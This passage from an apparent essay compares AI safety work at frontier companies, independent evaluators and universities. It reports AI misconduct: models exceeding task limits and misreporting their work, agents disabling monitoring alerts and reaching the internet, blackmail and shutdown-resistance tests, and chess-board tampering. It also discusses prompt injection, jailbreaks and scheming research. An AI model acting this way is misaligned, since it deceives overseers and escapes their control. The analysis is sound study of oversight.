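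This advantage is greatest where researchers can measure success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check. AI systems could produce convincing work containing errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a company could then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. More computing power would only give the company more work to check. People still have to decide what to measure, because automated researchers need a benchmark to improve against, and anyone can build one, including people outside the companies.

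### A release that internal tests stopped

Internal safety staff can also affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model acted outside the limits of its tasks without checking back, and was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

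OpenAI publicly confirmed its decision to shelve the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic for business customers, so going nearly two months without the planned upgrade was probably a real sacrifice.

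OpenAI's decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they reliably will. The company faced intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and might have decided differently under less scrutiny. Its customers also had their own reasons to want an assistant that stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work.

Internal tests can also make a model look safer than outside tests do. OpenAI described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. The tests were different, so both findings may be right, but a customer who read only OpenAI's would have missed the important finding about supply-chain attacks.

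Holding back a release does nothing about accidents during training and testing. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Nobody outside the company could have stopped the run, although two and a half hours is a long time when an agent has already got out.

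### Safety work as product work

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the frontier companies, thinks safety researchers who join them do more harm than good. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies build more useful products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. He also thinks looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

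Ellen is clearly right that safety work has commercial value. Few customers would give an assistant access to their email if it might blackmail them. But a safer product can be good for both the company and the public. The work would do net harm only if it added more danger, by speeding up or legitimising dangerous development, than it removed. Neither he nor his opponents offer an estimate of either effect.

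The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at these companies, disagreed with Ellen, telling him that even a non-safety role there could be the best career step for some people. Another reader argued that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job, someone less concerned will take it and the safety-washing will continue. Ellen replies that this argument covers only one person's decision. He thinks that if a whole community and its career advisers stopped endorsing the companies, many more people would see the work as something to restrict.

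That disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has tried the boycott. The reader's argument is more convincing for someone deciding whether to take a particular job. It doesn't help a donor much, because a company that profits from safety work has its own reasons to pay for it.

The blackmail test doesn't fit the charge of safety-washing well. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said its purpose was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). So the test was partly meant to persuade, but its message was that Anthropic's own model could behave terribly. Few companies would choose that message for marketing, although a company can gain from appearing candid.

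Chughtai also questions whether one more person at a company adds much. Far more people want to join these safety teams than the teams can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good. New hires also mostly work on research programmes that others have chosen. He says most of the promising programmes began elsewhere and moved into the companies once they looked useful, and gives the example of AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. If he is right, the companies are better at developing and applying ideas than at originating them, and concentrating nearly everyone there would risk cutting off their supply of new ideas.

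### Safety staff at the organisations that use AI

Some risks arise only when a model is used outside the company that made it. Suppose a bank builds an agent on a frontier model and lets it change customers' records. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the agent follows it. The model's weakness contributed to the failure, but so did the bank's decisions about which documents the agent would read and what it could change.

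*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, argues that every organisation adopting AI needs its own safety staff. Airlines have safety departments even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, American banking regulators told banks to manage the risks of the quantitative models they use, including those built by others, and to have informed people challenge those models. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to provide human oversight and monitor how the systems run.

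The essay also reports that 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some capacity, but fewer than 12% describe their governance as well defined and resourced. Its author works in this field and admits to being biased by it, but the argument holds up. The bank's staff can remove the agent's permission to change records, while the model's developer may not know the agent has that permission.

Outsiders can't retrain the model to be harder to fool, and the essay concedes that interpretability and some security work belong mostly at the frontier companies. The case for doing most safety work inside those companies therefore applies to making the model itself safer. If "safety work" includes making every use of a model safe, the companies could never do most of it.

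### Who decides when safety is expensive

A safety team inside a company has as much influence as the company's leaders allow. Chughtai notes that many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. Employees do have some power, but in 2023 they used it to help Sam Altman return as chief executive after the board removed him.

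Employees' judgement may also change without anyone giving an order. People tend to adopt the views of those they work with, and staff who own shares make more money when the company does well. Chughtai says that until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements.

Written commitments don't solve the problem if the company can rewrite them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

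A defender could reply that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Chughtai lists a version of this argument as a reason to join a company, but warns that it can't be true of every company at once. The argument also leaves safety staff in a weak position, because a pause would hurt the company most when competition is closest.

Companies do sometimes pause training. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. That shows its leaders will accept delays in some circumstances, but they also decided when this one should end.

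California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to take some of that discretion away. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the suit, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

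OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that California's suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives his reply and some of Bonta's evidence, including OpenAI's own report in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

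Bonta's account of OpenAI's culture is an allegation that a court will have to test. It could be true even if other companies have the same problem, since they could all be moving too fast. But even if Bonta wins, OpenAI's own staff would have to make its testing safer. He is asking for someone outside the company to have the power to insist on it.

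## The case for independent evaluators, private and public

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Supporters of independent evaluators want outsiders to find the weaknesses behind such incidents earlier, while the company can still fix them, and to give customers, insurers and governments more reliable evidence than the company's own claims. They also argue that small outside organisations will pursue research ideas that companies and universities pass over. Readers can accept one argument and reject the other, and acting on them would require different kinds of organisation.

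### Why a company shouldn't be the only judge

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a company's tests of its own models. The company has a limited view, because its staff can't include experts on every possible harm and close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. It also has an incentive to be lenient, because it decides whether a model is safe enough to release while competing to release first. Managers under that pressure can push safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early.

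Even an honest company could miss harms it hasn't thought to test for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between searching for failures of a known kind, which software does well, and noticing kinds of harm that nobody has listed. For example, a company might run a million automated attempts to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot in English without learning that a polite request in another language works. The paper recommends lasting outside participation in testing, including a regular budget for evaluators outside the West. It compares this with clinical trials, where the US drug regulator made the inclusion of women a standing expectation in 1993 instead of relying on goodwill.

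Government testers have found problems that OpenAI's own tests didn't reveal, as with CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent and the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain simulations with GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, a second team with different skills and tests found different problems. Neither case suggests that OpenAI hid anything.

A competitor could also be that second team, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. So a company's limited view is a reason to have more testers, but not necessarily independent ones. The incentive problem is the reason to want testers with no model to sell, since two competitors might both prefer that neither tests the other's models too thoroughly.

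### What an audit would cover

Most outside evaluators test a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and to look for four kinds of risk:

- people misusing its models, for example for cyberattacks or weapons
- models doing damage that nobody intended, such as deleting important files
- thieves stealing model weights or users' data
- harms that develop as people interact with chatbots, such as emotional dependence or self-harm

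Brundage and colleagues list the risks an auditor would examine. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. When Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered every serious incident involving a frontier system.

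If a company promises that only a few vetted employees can use a version of its model without safeguards, nobody can check that by testing the public chatbot. An auditor would have to look at access logs, interview staff and perhaps try to use the restricted model without permission. Six months after the paper came out, the Hugging Face attack began during a test, so an auditor who looked only at OpenAI's released products would have missed the danger.

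Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly vouch for one system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole. Only an auditor at the fourth level could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. They think the top two aren't yet feasible. So for now, an audit can do more to reassure people who think a company may be careless than people who think it may be lying.

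An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, watch for changes and withdraw the conclusion when the conditions no longer apply.

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and state institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. They thought the sector could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels if it recruited more widely, but couldn't immediately audit every company at the highest level.

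They propose recruiting some auditors from universities by giving professors and doctoral students extra training and paid work on audits. They also want governments to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, and to require audits of the AI they buy for sensitive uses such as defence and health. To stop auditors from competing to be lenient, they propose an overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new overseer could take away a careless auditor's accreditation.

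Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and would gain from more demand for audits. But an overseer with the power to discipline auditors would also burden those organisations, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the plan.

### Private evaluators or government ones

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work, with governments setting the rules and supervising the auditors. They think governments will struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that no single institution should have too much power over AI oversight. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine other high-risk industries arrange their audits, and gives governments a larger role. Eight of its cases are American and one, large online platforms, is European.

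They rated up to seven features of each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Four of the features make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly things could go for third parties, how costly it is to verify that a firm is following the rules, and how sensitive the information is that an auditor must see. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are and how much attention the public pays. Some of the measures are crude. They measured public attention, for example, by counting Google News results.

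| What auditors check | Average score (1 = low, 3 = high) |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear power plants | 2.7 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.4 |
| Medical software | 2.3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity at defence contractors | 1.9 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 |
| Risks of financial securities | 1.5 |
| Annual reports of listed companies | 1.4 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 |
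| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 |

Government bodies tended to be more involved where criticality and market concentration were high. From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derived three steps for deciding who should audit. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, because a critical audit needs a government body or a government-appointed auditor. The second is to consider efficiency, including how many audits there will be and who has, or could easily build, the necessary staff, skills and access. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers. A government can go through these steps separately for designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

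Radio devices, such as wireless routers, have low criticality because a faulty one does relatively little harm and an auditor can check it without extensive trials or secret information. Manufacturers also make too many different devices for a government to test them all. In the United States, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors with fewer than 30 staff.

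By contrast, government bodies judge cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, using evidence collected by government inspectors and the plants' own staff. An attack could be catastrophic, auditors need restricted information, and a few firms dominate the industry.

Running a benchmark is the AI equivalent of testing a router. An evaluator puts a standard set of questions to a model through its public interface. The questions and answers are rarely sensitive, much of the work is automatic, and private firms can compete to do it well. Stein and colleagues would also leave most audits of companies' governance and security to private firms under public supervision, because auditors already do similar work in other industries.

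When testers with deep access to a model check it for threats to national security, they are doing the equivalent of a nuclear inspection. For example, testers who can see a model's internal workings might try to get it to help with a biological weapon. Stein and colleagues think government staff, or experts the government appoints, should do these tests.

Stein and colleagues' comparison can't settle how much AI testing governments should do, because advanced AI could score anywhere from below power-grid cybersecurity to above nuclear plants. It supports heavy government involvement only if the risks are severe and uncertain, which many opponents of regulation dispute. The study also recorded who does the auditing in each industry but didn't measure how well it works. American aviation has one of the largest public roles in the study, yet Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX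 disasters partly on regulators letting Boeing certify too much of its own work.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and that a government body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI stayed highly critical and concentrated. The British institute, with over 100 people, is at the bottom of that range. CAISI's 2026 appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 people, enough to investigate about two threats at a time.

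### Who should write the tests

Writing a test and running it are separate jobs that may suit different organisations. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) adapt Stein and colleagues' approach so that it covers writing tests. A state institute could write a test alone or with hired experts, outside groups could write it with grant funding, or an AI company could write it.

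Under this proposal, a government would choose who writes a test in two stages. It would first identify who has the expertise, money, security clearances and access to models that the test needs. Among those candidates, it would look for the one that would be quickest and independent enough for the danger in question. If the best candidate had a conflict of interest, the government would also consider whether it could tell if the test didn't work.

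Thurnherr and colleagues would have a state institute write the test for whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because that test may require classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to test whether a model helps amateurs by collecting information that is already public, since that requires biologists but little secret information. For this second kind of test, they would perhaps also oblige companies to write tests that others can check. They recommend the same approach for testing whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks through its public interface.

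Both biological tests concern a potential catastrophe, but the answers differ because only one test requires classified information and deep access. Governments therefore don't need to take over the testing for every catastrophic risk. They can leave many of those tests to outside groups and keep their own small staff free for work that nobody else can legally do.

Speed can also matter more than independence. Thurnherr and colleagues say that if a danger is close and no adequate test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so, and that may be a company.

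They also warn against relying entirely on a state institute, since it could lose its budget. CAISI's recent loss of staff shows that a public evaluator can weaken for other reasons too. A government that also paid for private evaluators would have some protection, provided it didn't cut their funding at the same time.

### Whether evaluations can give assurance

Evaluators often admit that their tests can establish little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes evaluation as an immature science. Changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can foresee every situation in which a model could do harm. The paper quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. A worrying score can also mislead, because a model that answers biology questions correctly may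 still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the field, wrote in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. These evaluations matter because many companies have promised to take specific precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. If a test misses the capability, the company won't take the precautions.

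Evaluation is getting harder as models improve. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying that models now recognise tests so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. In the same article, Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says that results are less accurate for systems of several agents than for single models, because there are many more sources of variation. Tests also leave large gaps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that most of them measure what text models can do, and neglect how people interact with AI and how it affects larger systems.

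These are good reasons to doubt any certificate of safety, but not to leave testing to the companies, which use the same methods and have more reason to read an unclear result favourably. Much of an audit also doesn't require predicting how a model will behave. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a company restricted access to its model weights, or delayed a release when its own policy required it.

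Tests are also better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. When CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, OpenAI didn't need a mature science of evaluation to know it had something to fix. If the attack had failed, OpenAI would have learned much less, because a more patient attacker might still have succeeded. An evaluator can disprove a claim of safety with one good finding, but can support it only gradually, by trying and failing to break the system in many different ways.

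Narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. According to the AI Security Institute, members of an international network of state institutes agree that an evaluation needs a clear objective, often to gather evidence about a particular claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence for one such claim, that current AI systems don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. That is reassuring about one kind of danger, but similar evidence could be less reliable for future models if they recognise tests.

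Evaluators can also influence policy without certifying anything. One reader of the online essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* replied that evaluators' work had helped bring about AI laws in places including the EU, New York and California. This is weak evidence, since the reader offered it as an impression. Still, a government can reasonably act on a test that reveals a danger, even if no test can prove that a model is safe.

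### Whether evaluators are too small

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations. He told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. The companies whose models they test have thousands of employees and far more computing power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

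SecureBio couldn't have gained the other 16 days by hiring more staff. Palisade Research's head of policy told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Brundage and colleagues describe other obstacles that companies could remove, such as mid-test model updates and severe limits on how fast an evaluator can query a model.

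A donor who gives an evaluator more money may therefore get less extra testing than expected. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that state institutes should negotiate access for outside groups. This would help even the smallest groups and make them less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would not settle whether an evaluator can be truly independent of a company.

Evaluators don't need to match a company's headcount, because they check models rather than build them. But the shortage of evaluators will matter more if the law comes to rely on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent external evaluations, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. If there aren't enough assessors, a company could comply without an external evaluation. A law requiring audits of every frontier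 company, like the bill OpenAI has endorsed, could instead lead evaluators to do superficial work to keep up with demand.

### Whether the field needs more organisations

The sector can grow through new organisations as well as larger ones. In 2023, advocates of starting more AI safety organisations argued that existing ones were turning away applicants who could have done useful work within months, and that training programmes were also rejecting good candidates. Few people with families or established careers would risk working alone on a short grant, but many would join an organisation if somebody else started it. The advocates suggested that donors pay small groups for six months to a year and see which ones worked. If a group failed, the loss would be small because its members could take what they had learned to another.

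Sceptics thought the real shortage was of good research plans and experienced supervisors for newcomers. They also doubted that a few more hires would matter much if a handful of exceptional researchers did most of the important work. Supporters replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, that a new group could begin by repeating or extending others' work, and that nobody can reliably identify the exceptional researchers in advance.

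Later events give supporters of new organisations some encouragement. OpenAI has chosen Apollo Research, which started in 2023, to assess its internal systems. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, according to the 2025 field count, though the most ambitious supporters wanted tenfold growth every two years. A few of the organisations on the count's list had closed by then. The list doesn't include what happened to their staff, so donors can't judge from it how much was lost when they closed.

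Money is no longer clearly the main constraint on the best-known evaluators, since pledges to METR have grown much faster than its staff. If experienced people are now scarcer than money, a new organisation could do harm by recruiting them from one that already works well. Donors should look for founders who can bring in people from ordinary technology jobs or universities and have time to train them.

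The best reason to fund small organisations is that they may choose different problems. Redwood Research, for example, worked on AI control before the companies took it up. Universities seem to have done little on it, judging by how few conference papers cover it. A small non-profit needs to persuade only one or two donors that an idea deserves a year's work. At a company, the same idea would have to compete with problems in the next model, and a doctoral student would have to consider whether it would lead to publications.

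AI control is a success picked in hindsight, so it isn't evidence of how many small groups produce little of value. A donor who funds speculative research should expect most projects to fail, but a government or insurer that relies on audits can't accept that failure rate. It needs an auditor with standard methods, enough trained staff and a good chance of still existing next year, which five people on a one-year grant can't offer.

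## The case for universities

Small non-profits can take up unusual ideas, but a one-year grant gives them little time to pursue one. A tenured professor, whom a university can dismiss only in exceptional circumstances, can work on the same idea for a decade. Supporters of universities argue that this job security, open publication and the training of students let academics do safety work that companies and evaluators have little reason to do. Critics reply that universities are slow, short of money and too focused on getting papers accepted.

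### Independence, publication and training

A university has no AI model to sell, so a professor who finds a flaw in a popular design doesn't hurt her employer's sales. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its first author, Emily Bender, was a professor at the University of Washington and kept her job after the paper came out. Some of her co-authors worked at Google, and one of them reportedly lost her job over the paper, although Google said she had resigned.

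Tenure protects fewer people than this example suggests. It doesn't cover the doctoral students who run most of the experiments, and a professor who relies on a single donor still has a reason to keep that donor happy.

Academics also share their code more often. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 papers from the NeurIPS conference that introduced new models. About 81% of all-academic teams had released their code, and the rate for all-company teams was estimated to be about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small and ends in 2021, but the difference matters for safety research because other people can find mistakes in an experiment much more easily if they can rerun it.

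Universities also train many of the people whom companies and evaluators later hire. In an early 2023 interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger, who then taught at Cambridge, said he had no grand research agenda for his group. He looked for people who understood machine learning and cared about AI safety, and let his seven doctoral students direct their own research. New staff at a company rarely get that freedom, which is good practice for anyone who will later lead a team.

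Demand for training is high. Applications to MATS, a mentoring programme for early-career researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. But a doctorate can take six years. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years will see little point in training a student who graduates in 2032. A funder who is less sure of the date has good reason to pay for some students, since the field will need experienced people if progress is slower.

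Universities also employ psychologists, lawyers, economists and biologists, and a small safety organisation could afford to keep few of them on staff. These specialists may notice problems that computer scientists miss, particularly in experiments that treat a model's behaviour as evidence of its goals.

### Reaching the rest of machine learning

Krueger's main argument for engaging academia is political as well as scientific. He doubts that technical work will ever make very powerful AI safe enough, so he thinks people will sometimes have to agree not to build or release certain systems. That would take wide support among academics and the public. In the interview he said he didn't think this was a problem "we can solve just with the die hard people" who are already convinced.

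He also thinks the safety community has made this harder by keeping its work to itself. In 2023 he urged safety researchers to publish in ordinary machine learning venues. Those he had asked about it said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Krueger suspected that not publishing also protected them from competition, because outsiders who wanted to work on a topic had to approach the people already in it, and better-qualified researchers were less likely to show that the work was wrong.

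Several readers of his post, *Publish or perish*, made a reasonable case for posting on forums instead of publishing in journals. They said that formatting a paper and getting it through review took time away from research, and that online comments brought faster and more public criticism. A former neuroscientist called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Others found the suggestion about competition implausible, since anyone can read a forum post. But a reader who wrote for both academics and forum readers said that forum authors often believed they were making progress when reviewers would quickly have shown that their work duplicated earlier research. Posting a properly written preprint would avoid most of the delay and still let other academics find and cite the work.

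A broader criticism is that people in a small, closely connected community tend to agree with each other. Transformer describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports complaints from specialists in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the computations inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

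*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. However, the study sorted researchers by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. It also looked only at the separation between safety and ethics, so it can't show whether safety researchers are cut off from machine learning as a whole.

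The charge is weaker on that question than it was in 2023. A reader of the Transformer article replied that most MATS participants now publish at a main conference, which is consistent with the programme's high rank among lead organisations in the 2026 classification. The same classification suggests that the insular community no longer writes most of the published research, though it still employs many of the specialists and receives much of the philanthropic money.

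### Apes, scheming and the need for controls

The most detailed version of the groupthink charge concerns research on scheming, or "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which her trainers took for an original phrase. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what happened in them. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also seemed to produce strings of signs more or less at random until he got food or tickles. After Terrace published his results,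 funding for the field disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't define in advance what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. They add that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believe very powerful AI is close. As far as they could tell, none of the main experiments they reviewed had passed peer review.

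Summerfield and colleagues give three examples. In the first, GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who tell this story usually leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated the browser. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers and found that they did, which could mean only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues did accept that study's claim about OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

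They also suggest a useful control. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and report it as alarming when the model sometimes picks the wrong one. Researchers could run the same experiment with a harmless conflict, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as often, the result probably reflects how it handles contradictory instructions more than any wish to survive.

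A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers, including the blackmail study, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He replied that the need for controls depends on what an experiment is for. If researchers want to know how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary use, a result without a control is almost useless. If they want to know whether a model could carry out a complicated deception at all, one clear demonstration may be enough. If they are disputing a company's claim that its model always follows the rules, a single failure disproves the claim, however contrived the situation.

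He also defended words such as "pretending", arguing that a model can play a character with beliefs and aims, and that users mostly deal with that character. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors, whose roles reveal little about their own desires. But unlike an actor, a model playing a blackmailer can have access to someone's real email. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it* reports that Apollo Research made the same point about its own tests, saying that models that were only role-playing could still cause real harm.

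The distinction between the purposes of experiments answers much of the critique. Anthropic used the blackmail test to find a gap in its training and then reduced the behaviour, which it could do without knowing how often Claude would blackmail people in real offices. But the critics are right that journalists and politicians tend to treat a failure in a staged test as a prediction of real-world behaviour, and that researchers who want to persuade policymakers have some reason not to correct them.

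Newer work has adopted some of the design that the critics wanted. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the conditions of each scenario separately to show which ones lead an agent to scheme. It also separates an agent's willingness to scheme from its ability to do so when given guidance. But another model simulated the results of the agents' actions, and the models tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in September 2026. Careful experiments take time, and AI models may be obsolete before a paper about them is published.

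### Slow reviews, small papers and low pay

Peer review should catch the kind of mistakes that Summerfield and colleagues found. *Against EA community received wisdom*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement is behind much of the field's funding, calls peer review by prestigious journals or conferences "the best institution ever invented for collaborative truth-seeking". Peer review in machine learning often falls short of that. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and Transformer reports that so many overworked academics use ChatGPT to do it that the ICML conference extended its ethics statement to condemn this.

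Even good peer review is too slow for some purposes. By the time a conference publishes a paper on a flaw in a new model, the company may be about to replace the model. The delay matters much more for a warning to users than for a general result about how models learn, so it is a better argument against asking universities to do pre-release testing than against funding their research.

Academic careers also reward the wrong things. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, 2025) describes a system that often rewards prestigious publications and citation counts. Researchers can respond by splitting one result into several papers, each just large enough for a conference to accept. These incentives most discourage work that is useful but not new. If a state institute finds a dangerous flaw in one model, somebody should check the next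 five models for it, but a doctoral student who spent a year doing so would have little to show a hiring committee.

The same incentives influence which subjects academics choose. The reader who defended MATS said some participants don't publish at conferences because academics find their kind of work uninteresting. The reader's example was Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A funder can partly correct for this by paying for replications and long projects that conferences wouldn't reward. A funder that asks only for papers will probably get the ones academics would have written anyway.

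Low pay is another problem. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Many students still apply, so low pay probably does more harm later, when newly qualified researchers and experienced engineers compare university posts with company offers. If a researcher joins a company's safety team, the university has still trained someone for the field, but it has lost a supervisor for the next group of students.

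### The gap in computing power

Besiroglu and colleagues found that universities had fallen far behind in building large machine learning models by the early 2020s. They studied 650 notable models and looked at the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic groups built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% a decade later. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

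Academics adapted by studying models that companies gave away. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers about models of that type more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues expected this shift to continue, and predicted that universities would play a smaller part in developing and scrutinising the largest models because companies would keep the best ones closed.

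Later figures show that most academics still work on a small scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the specialised chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers at leading natural language processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that said how many GPUs they used, only 11.7% reported nine or more.

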